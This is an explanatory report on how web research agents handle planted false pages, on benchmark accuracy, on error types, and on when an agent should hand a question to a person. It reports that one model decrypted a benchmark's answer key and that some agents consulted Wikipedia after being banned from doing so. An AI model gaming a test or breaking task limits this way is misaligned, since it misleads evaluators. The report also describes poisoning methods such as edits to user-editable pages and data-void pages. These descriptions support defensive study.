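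Systems with similar numbers of right answers failed in very different ways. The table shows some results for the setting where every document was false. "No answer" includes saying "I don't know", reaching the limit of 100 searches and failing to finish the answer in the required format.

| System | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 10.5% | 89.5% | 0% |
| DR Tulu | 11.1% | 59.1% | 29.8% |
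| GPT-5 nano, low effort | 23.0% | 45.2% | 31.8% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 29.0% | 26.0% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 24.2% | 8.2% | 67.5% |

GPT-5 mini at high effort gave few wrong answers, mostly because it kept searching until it reached its search limit. This uses many searches, but it is safer than Search-R1's confident errors. Search-R1 also did not take into account where its information came from. When every document was accurate but came from a junk website, it got 79% right, compared with 80% when the sources were respectable. Ignoring the source did no harm in that test, but it would if a junk site were wrong.

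The right answers in the table had little to do with good use of evidence. When given only false documents, the 12 systems averaged 34% correct on HotpotQA and 0.3% on BrowseComp-Plus. The models could already answer many of the HotpotQA questions from their training. GPT-5 mini at medium effort answered 66% of the HotpotQA questions correctly with no search tool, and 60% when everything it found was false.

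Making half the documents false lowered these systems' scores by only 18 points, while a single false page lowered the strong models' scores in *DRNOISE* by at least 66. The two tests used different models and questions, and they also differed in what other evidence was available alongside the false pages. Rousseau and colleagues generated each false document separately, so the false ones tended to contradict one another while the true ones agreed. Some of the false documents were also absurd, such as one that described the composer Claude Debussy as a strict 17th-century writer of fugues. The false page about Orison was plausible, and it was the only page that answered the question directly.

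### Pages that anyone can edit

Research agents often return to the same few forum threads and wiki entries when they get similar questions. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) found in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* that a short false recommendation added to one of these pages can reach the reports on many related questions. In a simulation with 460 questions about health supplements, a research system recommended a nonexistent compound in 10% of its reports.

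The experiments changed only what the agents received, not the public pages, so they didn't test how long a false post would stay up before a moderator removed it. They used three open systems running on GPT-4o-mini, an old and fairly weak model, and covered topics on which people often ask forums for advice. The rates may therefore be quite different for current commercial products. But the threat is real, since moderators of several online communities reported attempts of this kind after an early version of the paper appeared.

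Products also differ in how much they rely on pages written by users. Across the same 176 questions, these pages made up 12.1% of the citations from Gemini Deep Research but only 0.4% of those from OpenAI's. Excluding them would block false posts, but the agent would also lose first-hand advice that may not exist anywhere else.

### Telling the agent to verify

The easiest remedy is to add an instruction to the prompt. *DRNOISE* tested a general instruction to make sure that the documents supported the answer, and to keep searching instead of stopping at the first plausible answer. GPT-5.4's score rose from 12 to 28. The score rose to 67 with a more specific instruction, which said that some documents might be summaries that state an answer directly. The agent was to check these against the underlying records and trust the records if the two conflicted. Requiring two independent records for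 every answer gave a score of 64.

The specific instructions worked much better because they came close to describing the trap. Someone writing a prompt for everyday use won't know what the next false page will look like. Records also aren't always more reliable than summaries, because whoever wrote a summary may have noticed and corrected an error in the records. The 67 is best read as evidence that GPT-5.4 can check a claim properly when it knows what to check.

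Zhu and colleagues tried telling the agent to treat everything it retrieved as unverified until a primary source or several independent sources supported it. This instruction didn't mention any particular kind of document. They also tried a second agent that checked the finished report claim by claim. The table shows the share of DeerFlow's reports that adopted the false conclusion. The figures with a defence are ranges across the three models.

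| Defence | Reports that adopted the false conclusion |
|---|---|
| None | 60–76% |
| Instruction to verify | 37–57% |
| Second agent checks the report | 20–58% |
| Both | 15–62% |

With Intern-S1-Pro, using both defences gave 62%, worse than using the instruction alone (57%) or the second agent alone (58%). One likely reason is that the second agent searched the same mix of true and false documents, so it could find a false one again and treat it as confirmation.

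A checker may do better if it looks for evidence against the answer first. *FALCA* (2026) describes a second agent told to attack the proposed answer and to search for refuting evidence before supporting evidence. In the supplier example, this agent would look for a late delivery by Orison. One such record is enough to reject Orison, whereas proving that Brindle is the right answer means checking all of its shipments and ruling out the other suppliers.

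### Do the tests resemble the web?

The main objection to *DRNOISE* is that it favours the false page, which states its answer outright, while the agent has to piece together the correct one. On the web, many pages state the correct answer to a common question plainly. The test also includes a false page for every question, far more than most users will meet. If an agent came across such a page on one question in 50 and accepted it 80% of the time, its accuracy would fall by at most 1.6 percentage points.

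The test's results partly support the objection. When a page stating the true answer replaced one set of records, GPT-5.4's score rose from 12 to 63. But the agent still switched to the false answer on 29 of the 81 questions it had originally answered correctly, so the difficulty of finding the truth explains much, but not all, of the effect.

Tests with real search results also tend to find smaller effects. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) replaced the top search result with a forged page that appeared to come from an authoritative source and promoted a product or service. Across 13 models and 44 questions on health, finance, law and consumer technology, the agents recommended it 14.2% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. DeepSeek V4 Flash recommended it 22.7% of the time, compared with switching to the false answer on 98% of the questions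 in *DRNOISE*. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the figures were 25.0% and 73%. The comparison is rough, because an agent may find it easier to ignore an unfamiliar brand than to reject a plausible fact. The average across models rose to 24.8% when three forged sources of different kinds agreed.

Accurate documents that answer a slightly different question from the user's do even less damage. When Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) added such documents in *Lazy Grounding*, accuracy fell by an average of 5.9 points, and by 17.3 at most.

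The 54.7% that Zhu and colleagues found with one document is harder to reconcile with the objection, because their agents could also read real search results. But some of the false conclusions were about things that don't exist, such as the command in the chemistry program. Real web pages seldom mention that a command doesn't exist, so the agents may have found nothing to contradict the false document.

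The real web has gaps of this kind too. In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) published one page on each of 56 topics with little reliable content online, then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about those topics. The planted page turned up in 31% of the responses, and responses that cited the page or used its content included a warning only 26.8% of the time. However, a response can cite a page without presenting its claims as true, and the study tested ordinary chatbots with web search, which read less than a research agent does.

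The objection is therefore strong for common questions but weak for obscure ones. An agent asked for the capital of France will find the answer on many pages. The journalist who wants Veldmoor's 2021 estimate for its swimming pool is in much the same position as someone asking about Brindle and Orison. If a local blog wrongly gives the estimate as £8 million, the only evidence against it may be a committee paper that the agent has to find in the council's archive.

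## How often are the finished answers right?

Even when nobody plants false pages, a research agent can search badly or misread what it finds. On hard questions with one short answer, the best agents are now right about nine times in ten. Long reports are less reliable. In a test from late 2025, 8% to 11% of the statements in reports from the main commercial systems contradicted Wikipedia.

### Short questions with one answer

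The best-known test of short answers is BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that OpenAI released in April 2025. Its writers started with a fact and described it through several conditions that each fit many things, so the answer is hard to find but quick to check. An example about Veldmoor might be to name a public pool that stands on built-up ground, cost almost 50% more than its council first expected, and has sunk by more than a centimetre since it opened. Anyone given the name Aldermere Baths could confirm these details from a few documents, but no single query leads to the name.

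According to the original BrowseComp paper, OpenAI's Deep Research answered 51.5% of the questions correctly at launch, while GPT-4o with ordinary browsing answered 1.9% correctly. People searching without AI help gave up on about 70% of the questions, which they were allowed to do after two hours. Agents reached 90% accuracy about a year later.

| Date | System | Right |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI Deep Research | 51.5% |
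| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.7% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 90.1% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.4% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.8% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% |

All these scores come from the developers. The last three are in *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of that model, and the GPT-5.5 Pro figure is on a public leaderboard kept by Steel.dev. The leaderboard also lists two models that anyone can download, Kimi K3 at 91.2% and the much smaller AREX-2 at 84.0%.

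Teams of agents score slightly higher than single agents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that ten copies of a pre-release version working together got 93.6% of answers right, 3.1 points more than the best single agent. The team worked nearly six times as fast but cost more.

Developers measure these scores under generous conditions. OpenAI reports the best result from any level of reasoning effort. Anthropic allowed Opus 5 up to 10 million tokens per question, with the system starting to summarise its history at 200,000. But the high scores don't depend on the developers' own set-ups, since Opus 5 also came close to 90% in OpenRouter's tests when it had enough search turns.

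### Leaked answers

BrowseComp's questions have been public since 2025, and some of the answers have leaked. OpenAI encrypted the published answers to keep them out of search results, but OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026) reports that the model inferred it was taking BrowseComp and decrypted the answer key.

Anthropic then searched Opus 4.6's runs again with a better detector and published the corrections in its *System Card* (2026). The detector found three more improper solutions by the single agent, which lowered its score from 83.97% to 83.73%. It found eleven by the team of agents. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and ran those eleven questions again, the team still got eight right, so its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

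The leaks the new detector found therefore made little difference. But inspecting a run catches answers copied from a web page more reliably than answers memorised in training. Opus 5's training data extends to May 2026, more than a year after the questions came out, so it may include some of the answers.

A test with new questions would help to rule out memorisation. GPT-5.5 scored 84.4% on BrowseComp but only 46% on K-BrowseComp, which has newer questions about the Korean web. The gap doesn't prove that GPT-5.5 memorised anything, because K-BrowseComp also allowed only ten searches and used a different language.

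### What the test leaves out

Every BrowseComp question has one fixed answer, and the marker checks only whether the agent's final answer matches it. Real questions are often less clear. "How much did Aldermere Baths cost?" has two defensible answers, and the surveyor and the engineer disagree about how far the pool has sunk. An agent can do well on BrowseComp without having to explain such a disagreement or admit that no record exists.

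The marker also doesn't check the evidence, so it would pass an answer that relies on false corroboration, as a third of the answers in the Yuanbao audit did. A score of 91% is good evidence that an agent can find an obscure fact, but much weaker evidence that a reader could trust the citations or that the agent could write a sound ten-page report.

### Long reports

In an early test of citations, published in March 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. More than 60% of the answers were wrong. The test is now mostly of historical interest because it involved single questions and developers have since replaced the models behind those tools.

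Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whole reports in *Wiki Live Challenge*. They asked research agents to write encyclopedia articles on 100 subjects without consulting Wikipedia, then compared the results with Wikipedia's own articles. They chose articles created between March and December 2025 so that models were unlikely to have seen them in training. Wikipedia's editors had reviewed each one and given it "Good Article" status.

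The language model Gemini 2.5 Flash split the texts into single facts and checked whether the agent's article agreed with, omitted or contradicted each fact in the Wikipedia article. It also read the pages the agent had cited and judged whether they supported the agent's statements. The table shows some of the results for articles the team collected in December 2025.

| System | Wikipedia's facts covered | Statements contradicting Wikipedia | Statements their cited page supported | Statements contradicting their cited page |
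|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Deep Research | 28.8% | 7.6% | 67.0% | 4.2% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 29.2% | 7.7% | 28.3% | 3.0% |
| OpenAI o3 Deep Research | 25.1% | 9.1% | 57.4% | 4.0% |
| Qwen-3-max Deep Research | 22.2% | 10.4% | 61.4% | 6.9% |
| Grok Deep Search | 20.7% | 11.4% | 60.6% | 5.0% |
| LangChain with GPT-5 | 21.0% | 10.5% | 67.6% | 3.1% |
| LangChain with GPT-4.1 | 7.1% | 24.7% | 7.3% | 2.9% |

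Every system contradicted Wikipedia more often than it contradicted its own sources. A reader who checks the citations will therefore miss some errors, because an agent can accurately report an unreliable page. The rates are estimates, since some contradictions may come from errors in Wikipedia or by the model that did the checking.

Few statements contradicted the page they cited, but many lacked support. For Gemini 3 Pro, the cited page supported 67% of statements, contradicted 4%, and did neither for about 29%. In some cases the page didn't contain the claim. In others the citation was missing or in the wrong place, or a paywall blocked the checker. Wang and colleagues therefore treat the support figure as a supplementary measure. Perplexity, for example, probably scored low because it cites only some of the pages it uses.

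The result for LangChain with GPT-4.1 is hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues suggest that it followed its sources but the sources were wrong. However, it gave few citations, so it had few opportunities to contradict its sources. Of the statements that the cited page either supported or contradicted, the page contradicted 29%, compared with 4% for LangChain with GPT-5. This assumes that both citation columns count the same statements. If they do, LangChain with GPT-4.1 was also unfaithful to its sources.

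Omissions were far more common than contradictions. Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research had the best coverage, but it included only 31% of Wikipedia's facts. Some omissions are reasonable, since a good short report leaves things out. But the agents tended to omit precise details. On parasitic ants, they all covered the general definitions, but none found precise figures such as gene counts.

Some agents also ignored the ban on Wikipedia. Perplexity attributed 34% of its statements to the article it was supposed to replace, and Gemini 3 Pro attributed 23%. The team removed these statements before measuring coverage, but copying may still have inflated the systems' other scores.

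A model judge rated Gemini 3 Pro's articles above Wikipedia's in 58% of comparisons across 39 criteria for style, neutrality and breadth, even though Gemini's articles covered less than a third of the facts in Wikipedia's. The judge's verdicts matched people's in 84% of the 390 comparisons that the team checked by hand.

Newer models may do better, but not on every measure. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 was more accurate overall than Claude Opus 4.8 but made up factual claims slightly more often. This can happen if the newer model attempts questions that the older one would have declined.

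Scores for whole reports also depend heavily on which model marks them. DRACO, a test from Perplexity, has 100 research tasks based on real users' requests. It marks each report against a list of criteria written by experts, so a score of 80% would not mean that 80% of the statements were true. Anthropic notes that changing the marking model can shift scores by 10 to 25 points, although the ranking of the systems stays the same. Formatting errors can also affect scores. In earlier tests, Claude sometimes left out the tags showing where its report began and ended, so complete reports scored as if they were empty.

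### Where runs go wrong

You can't tell from a wrong answer which step caused it. Yu and colleagues read a sample of research agents' traces, drew up categories of mistakes, and then had GPT-5 read traces and label the mistakes using those categories. The categories separate failures in using tools from failures in searching and reasoning.

The analysis of the first group covered 19,574 steps that MiroThinker-30B, an open model, took on 403 questions from four tests. GPT-5 found a fault in 37% of the steps. The most common fault, at 36% of the total, was using a tool for the wrong job, such as pasting a web address into a search engine instead of opening the page. Another 28% came from choosing a general tool when a specialised one was available, and 16% from websites that block automated readers. In 9% of the faulty steps, the agent named a tool that didn't exist. Calls with broken formatting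 or missing details accounted for less than 2%.

These faults were often harmless. On GAIA, a test of questions that take several steps and tools, 72% of MiroThinker's steps had a fault, but it still got 63% of the answers right. On BrowseComp, only 25% of its steps had a fault, but it got just 17% of the answers right. An agent can usually tell when a page fails to open and try something else, but it is less likely to notice that it has been asking the wrong question.

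The second group of mistakes is closer to the cause of a wrong answer. The table shows how many runs out of 100 got each label on BrowseComp and on XBench-DS, a set of Chinese questions that require repeated searching. (MiroThinker's labels on BrowseComp add up to 106, so some runs may have more than one.)

| Label | MiroThinker, BrowseComp | GPT-5-mini, BrowseComp | MiroThinker, XBench-DS | GPT-5-mini, XBench-DS |
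|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ineffective queries | 47 | 41 | 4 | 3 |
| Relied on search snippets | 17 | 20 | 3 | 0 |
| Stopped too early | 4 | 20 | 1 | 75 |
| Overlooked evidence it had found | 12 | 2 | 18 | 2 |
| Kept following an irrelevant trail | 9 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| No error | 17 | 14 | 72 | 19 |
| Right answers | 17 | 15 | 73 | 41 |

MiroThinker kept searching but used poor queries or failed to use what it had found, while GPT-5-mini tended to stop too soon. Raising the minimum number of searches might help GPT-5-mini, but it would mostly lead MiroThinker to send more poor queries.

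Yu and colleagues point out that models with more error-free runs also gave more right answers, and take this as support for their categories. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because GPT-5 had the correct answer while labelling the runs, and its instructions defined success partly as finding everything in that answer. A run that missed the answer was therefore unlikely to be labelled error-free.

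On XBench-DS, GPT-5-mini gave 41 right answers but had only 19 error-free runs, so at least 22 right answers came from runs with a labelled mistake, mostly stopping too early. Those answers may have been lucky guesses or come from the model's training data. A user who saw only the answers couldn't have told these runs from the error-free ones.

The team compared Open Deep Research, running on GPT-5, with Step Deep Research, running on Step-3.5-Flash, on 100 tasks that called for long reports. A report could have more than one kind of error.

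| Error in the report | Open Deep Research | Step Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected a contradiction or relied too much on one source | 10 | 23 |
| Invented material that the sources didn't support | 25 | 80 |
| Drifted from the user's request | 51 | 7 |
| None of these | 44 | 13 |

Agents tend to invent information when the report's structure requires something that the evidence doesn't contain. If a user wants a table of building costs for six pools and the agent has found costs for only five, it may fill in the sixth from memory or make it up. Drift was rare in Step Deep Research, perhaps because it kept so closely to the requested structure that it invented whatever was missing.

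All these frequencies come from models well behind the current best. MiroThinker and GPT-5-mini got about one in six BrowseComp questions right, so their mistakes may be a poor guide to the mistakes of a model that gets nine in ten right.

### Do small errors multiply?

A simple calculation seems to show that long runs can't work. If each of n steps goes wrong with probability e, and any error ruins the answer, the chance of success is

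P = (1 − e)ⁿ

With 50 steps that are each right 98% of the time, P is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%. If the agent catches and repairs a share c of its errors, the formula becomes

P = (1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ

If an agent has a 2% chance of getting each of 50 steps wrong, catching and correcting half of its errors raises the chance that every step ends up right from 36% to 61% (0.99⁵⁰). To reach 90% without correcting any errors, it would have to get each step right 99.8% of the time.

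The arithmetic is correct, but its assumptions don't hold for research agents. Most of their steps aren't decisive, meaning that an error in one needn't ruin the answer. MiroThinker took about 47 steps per question on BrowseComp, and a quarter of them were faulty. If every fault had been fatal, it would have answered fewer than two questions in a million correctly, yet it got 17% right. In the search for the pool's cost, the first query returned ten useless pages and did no lasting harm, but misreading the £11.2 million contract as the full cost would have ruined the answer. If only five steps out of fifty are decisive, 98% reliability per step gives a 0.98⁵, or 90%, chance of a correct answer.

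Errors are also not independent. Suppose the agent makes no mistakes on the easiest 80% of questions but gets one step in ten wrong on the other 20%. Its average accuracy is still 98% per step, but it succeeds on about 80% of all questions, instead of the 36% expected if errors were independent, because the errors are concentrated in runs that would have failed anyway.

Errors clustered in the traces of Open Deep Research. Of its ten reports that neglected a contradiction, nine also invented material and drifted from the request. If the three errors had been independent, only about one report in the whole set would have contained all of them. Step Deep Research both neglected a contradiction and invented material in 18 reports, but about 18 would be expected even if the two errors were independent, since 80% of its reports contained inventions. Yu and colleagues nevertheless describe it as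 the system more prone to combined errors.

Dependence can also make a correct answer less likely. If an agent writes a wrong number into its notes, every later step may build on it. A check by the same model is likely to miss a mistake that the model rates as plausible, especially if the check draws on the same pages. The 61% figure assumes that the agent catches harmful errors as often as harmless ones. An agent that repairs every dead link but never corrects a misread source would catch many errors without becoming much more reliable.

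Counting the errors in a report is more useful than asking whether everything in it is right. If 7.6% of statements are wrong, a report with 50 statements will contain about four errors on average. That average is the same whether the errors are spread across most reports or concentrated in a few.

### Would a second run give the same answer?

Two runs on the same question can differ because a single changed query can lead to different pages, and the web may change between runs. An average score doesn't show how much an agent's results vary from run to run. An agent that is right 90% of the time might always fail on the same tenth of the questions, or it might have a one-in-ten chance of failing on each.

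Let pᵢ be the chance that the agent gets question i right, and suppose that the two runs are independent on any given question. The share of questions that both runs get right is then the average of pᵢ². Among agents with the same leaderboard score of 90%, this share can range from 81% to 90%, and the share that only one run gets right can range from 18% down to 0%.

OpenAI published results for repeated attempts at a different kind of task, working out how a program functions without seeing its source code. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of these tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If attempts were independent and every task had the same chance of success, four attempts would have solved 96%. When Sol failed the first attempt, it also failed the next three about 71% of the time.

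GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four, so only about 7% of its failures were followed by three more. Sol failed mostly on tasks it couldn't do, while Astra failed mostly by chance. These percentages don't carry over to research agents, because analyzing software is very different from searching the web. But running a research agent again also helps when it failed by chance, and does little when the question is beyond its ability.

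Several runs can repeat the same mistake, so they are most useful to a reader when they disagree. If one run puts the cost of Aldermere Baths at £11.2 million and another at £14.6 million, the reader knows to check the figure.

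## When should it hand the question to a person?

Escalation means handing a decision or question to a person instead of settling it alone. An agent that seldom escalates makes mistakes that a short question would have prevented, while one that escalates constantly leaves its user to do the research. How often an agent should escalate depends on how much trouble a question causes and how much harm a wrong answer would do.

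### The escalation threshold

Let p be the probability that the agent's answer is right, L the cost of a wrong answer and c the cost of asking, which includes the person's time and the delay. Answering has an expected cost of (1 − p) × L. If the person is certain to know the answer, asking costs only c. The agent should therefore ask when c < (1 − p) × L, which is the same as

p < 1 − c / L

The right-hand side is the escalation threshold. If an error is four times as bad as asking, the threshold is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. Suppose an agent is 70% sure that £14.6 million is the figure its user wants for the cost of Aldermere Baths. Answering has an expected loss of 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, compared with 1 for asking, so the agent should ask. At 80%, the expected loss from answering falls to 0.8, so it should answer. For a grant application, an error might be 100 times as bad as asking, which puts the threshold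 at 0.99.

In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove that this threshold has a lower expected cost than any other, provided that the agent estimates p accurately. Their proof also assumes that asking a person always leads to the right result.

But people make mistakes too. If the person is right with probability h, asking costs c + (1 − h) × L, and the agent should ask when

p < h − c / L

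With h = 0.9 and the same losses, the threshold falls from 0.75 to 0.65. The agent that is 70% sure should now answer, because asking has an expected loss of 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.4.

This is a form of the stopping rule for searches. Asking a person is like a search that changes the probability of being right from p to h, so the agent can compare asking with searching. If it is 60% sure, and a search costing 0.1 would make it 70% sure, the search has a net benefit of 0.1 × 4 − 0.1 = 0.3. Asking has a net benefit of 0.3 × 4 − 1 = 0.2, so the agent should search first.

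### What overconfidence does to the threshold

An agent has to use its own estimate of p, the probability that its answer is right, and that estimate may be too high. If it is too high by μ, an agent with a threshold of τ starts answering once the true probability reaches τ − μ. With τ = 0.75 and μ = 0.15, it answers whenever it is at least 60% likely to be right. At 65%, answering has an expected loss of 1.4, compared with 1 for asking a person.

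An underconfident agent asks too often. With μ = −0.15, it asks whenever the true probability is below 90%, so at 85% it incurs a cost of 1 to avoid an expected cost of 0.6. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that the expected cost rises as μ moves away from zero in either direction.

The bias can be much larger than 15 points. The models that Ou and colleagues tested were right at most 53% of the time when they were just over 90% confident. An agent like that would pass a threshold of 0.75 and answer, with an expected loss of almost 1.9. Developers could cancel the bias by raising the threshold if it were the same on every question, but an agent might be 30 points too confident about dates and 5 points about prices, and each would need its own correction.

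### From the reject option to learning to defer

The threshold is much older than language models. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces it to C. K. Chow's 1957 work on machines that sort inputs into classes. Such a machine may reject an input instead of classifying it. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) described the best rule for rejecting inputs and how the error rate depends on the rejection rate.

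If the penalty is 1 for an error and c for a rejection, the machine should reject an input when its most probable class has a probability below 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two classes and c = 0.2. The machine answers "positive" if the probability of that class is above 0.8, answers "negative" if it is below 0.2, and rejects anything in between. A probability of 0.88 leads to the same decision as 0.96. A research agent likewise needs accurate estimates mainly near its threshold.

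In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) distinguish ambiguity rejection, for inputs that could plausibly belong to more than one class, from novelty rejection, for inputs unlike anything in the training data. For a research agent, ambiguity resembles finding two good sources that disagree, and novelty resembles a subject on which the model learned very little. Novelty is probably the harder case, since the agent's estimate of p is also likely to be poor there.

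Chow's rule does not depend on who handles the rejected cases. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) proposed learning to defer, in which a model decides whether to pass a case on based on how well the next decision-maker is likely to handle it. One of their examples is a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, and is often wrong about the unpigmented kind. Under the reject option, it would pass all such cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should make the prediction itself. Similarly, a model that advises on bail should be less likely to defer to a judge who is biased against the defendant's group.

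Madras and colleagues prove that the reject option is the special case in which the decision-maker's expected loss is the same for every input. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give the general rule for a case x when asking is free. The model should defer if

max P(Y = y | x) ≤ P(M = Y | x)

where Y is the right answer, M is the expert's answer, and the maximum covers all possible answers y. The left side is p and the right side is h, so the model defers when the expert is at least as likely to be right. Adding a cost of asking gives the threshold h − c / L again, but p and h can now differ from case to case.

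The table applies both rules to invented examples in which an error costs four times as much as asking.

| What the agent doesn't know | Whom it could ask | p | h | Reject option: ask below 0.75 | Deferral: ask below h − 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which cost of the pool the user means | The user | 0.50 | 1.00 | Ask | Ask |
| How far the pool has sunk | A resident | 0.60 | 0.30 | Ask | Answer |
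| How far the pool has sunk | An independent engineer | 0.60 | 0.95 | Ask | Ask |

Mozannar and Sontag train the model and the deferral rule together by treating "defer" as one more class. If the expert handles one group of cases perfectly, a small model can then specialise in the others. A model trained alone would be fitted to both groups and might do badly on each.

*Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) reviews and extends later work that lets a model choose among several experts. By the same arithmetic, an agent should choose the person with the highest h − c / L, so a paid engineer may be a better choice than a neighbour who gives advice for free.

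These methods learn from records of an expert's past decisions. A research agent rarely has such records for its user, so it has to judge h from what that person is in a position to know.

### Asking in the middle of a run

So far the agent has had one decision to make, but during a run it can also search first and decide later. This may be the best choice even when p is already below the threshold.

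Suppose again that the penalty is 4 for an error and 1 for asking, and that the person is right 90% of the time. The agent is 60% sure of its answer (p = 0.6). A search, which carries a penalty of 0.1, will find a committee paper that is equally likely to raise p to 0.95 or to lower it to 0.25 without pointing to another answer.

| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Answer now | 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 |
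| Ask now | 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.4 |
| Search, then answer if p rises and ask if it falls | 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.9 |

On average, the search leaves the agent's confidence at 0.6, because it is equally likely to end at 0.95 or 0.25. The search is still worth running because half the time it avoids an unnecessary question to a person.

Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, treats the decision to hand over a task as an optimal stopping problem and calls it Bayesian self-escalation. His agent hands the task to a stronger model, not to a person. As it works, it keeps a belief b, the probability that its finished answer will be right, and updates it using signals such as how uncertain the model is about its next token. These signals aren't probabilities of success, so a program first learns from past runs with known outcomes how strongly each signal predicts success.

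Let κ be the cost of one more step, T the last step, and h the probability that the stronger model is right. A simple rule compares handing over now with finishing alone, and hands over when

b < h − c / L + (T − t) × κ / L

The extra term is there because an agent that hands over saves the cost of its remaining steps. But this rule ignores the value of waiting for more evidence. To include it, Shaikh works backwards from the last step. There, the lowest expected cost is

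V_T(b) = min{c + (1 − h)L, (1 − b)L}

and at each earlier step it is

Vₜ(b) = min{c + (1 − h)L, κ + E[Vₜ₊₁]}

The first option in each pair is to hand over. The second is to answer or, before the last step, to continue and choose again with an updated belief. Shaikh proves that the best policy is always a threshold on b, though the threshold can change from step to step.

He then simulated 40,000 questions, each taking up to 40 steps. An error cost 1, handing over cost 0.15 and each step cost 0.002.

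| Policy | Right | Cost of computing | Handed over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model alone | 60.1% | 0.080 | 0% |
| Always use the stronger model | 90.1% | 0.150 | 100% |
| Simple rule | 93.4% | 0.129 | 68% |
| Optimal stopping | 96.0% | 0.111 | 40% |

The simple rule handed over 62% of the questions at the first step, because its threshold there was 0.83 and the agent started with a belief of 0.60. The optimal threshold stayed between 0.02 and 0.08 until the last step, when it rose to 0.75. With such a small penalty for each step, the agent should nearly always wait for more evidence. When Shaikh made the penalty ten times as large, the best policy was to hand over at once. A single fixed threshold, tuned for the simulation, got 95.8% right with the same total penalty as optimal stopping, so the more complicated method added little.

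The policies beat the stronger model partly because the simulation makes that model equally reliable on easy and hard questions. Shaikh warns that the policies' advantage would shrink or disappear in practice.

Overconfidence did much more damage than a crude rule. When 30% of the questions that the weaker model would get wrong produced the same signals as right answers, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The agent handed over 37% of questions instead of 47%, although it needed more help. Shaikh proves that, under the simple rule, errors in the belief add at most L times their average size to the expected cost. He concludes that developers should improve calibration before they refine the rule. The simulation supports that advice, but the proof gives only an upper limit on the damage.

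In a test with real models, Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B attempted 257 programming tasks and could hand them to the 7B version. Alone, the small model solved 62.3% of the tasks and the larger one 80.9%. When the small model handed over as soon as its belief fell below a fixed threshold, the pair solved 74.7%. The pair generated slightly fewer tokens than the small model alone, because the small model abandoned failing attempts early. When the small model finished every attempt before deciding whether to hand over, the pair was just as accurate but used about 40% more tokens than the small model alone. These figures count tokens from both models equally, although a token from the larger model takes more computation to produce. The test didn't use the full optimal stopping method.

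The larger model solved only 54 of the 97 tasks on which the smaller one failed, or 56%, well below its overall 80.9%. People probably also do worse on the questions an agent gets wrong. In the threshold, h should therefore be the person's chance of being right on this question, not their usual success rate.

The agent also usually has to continue working after a person replies. A user might answer one question and leave the rest to the agent, whereas in Shaikh's model the stronger model takes over the task. A person may take hours to reply, so the agent should meanwhile work on any parts of the task that don't depend on the answer.

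### Which contradictions need a person

Another search can settle many contradictions with less effort than asking a person. A person is more useful when the answer depends on private knowledge, values or authority, or when an error would have serious consequences.

| What the answer depends on | Example from Veldmoor | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Private knowledge | Sources give two costs for the pool, and only the user knows which one the grant form requires | Ask the user |
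| Values | One adviser would close the pool to reduce risk, and another would keep it open for the swimmers | Set out the choice for whoever is responsible |
| Authority | The paper that would settle the cost is in a colleague's private folder | Ask for permission to open it |
| High stakes | The council will use the subsidence figure to decide whether the pool is safe | Consult an engineer before giving one figure |
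| A public record | Sources disagree about the date of the council's vote | Search the minutes |

For private knowledge about the user's purpose, h is close to 1, while p may stay low however long the agent searches. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to "book a flight to London", which leaves out the budget and the preferred departure time. A more capable model might guess better from past bookings, but its guess could still be wrong about what the user wants today.

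Authority doesn't fit the formula as neatly. An agent might correctly predict that a colleague would let it open the folder, but the colleague still has the right to decide. The formula does account for high stakes. As L grows, c / L approaches zero and the threshold rises towards h, but never above it. So a decision about public safety is a reason to find an engineer, not to ask a resident who knows less about subsidence than the agent.

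A question is worth asking only if the reply could change what the agent does. Dong and colleagues have the agent imagine each possible reply, estimate how good its best action would then be, and average the results. The value of a question q is

value(q) = Σ P(reply) × V(after reply) − V(now)

where V is the expected benefit of the best available action. The agent asks the question with the highest value, provided that the value exceeds the cost of asking. Suppose it thinks that the user wants the pool's total cost with 60% probability and the building contract otherwise. With an error cost of 4, asking which one removes an expected loss of 1.6 and costs 1. Asking whether the user would like a chart costs just as much and does nothing to settle the figure. Giving both figures might cost the reader only 0.1, though, which is better than asking either question.

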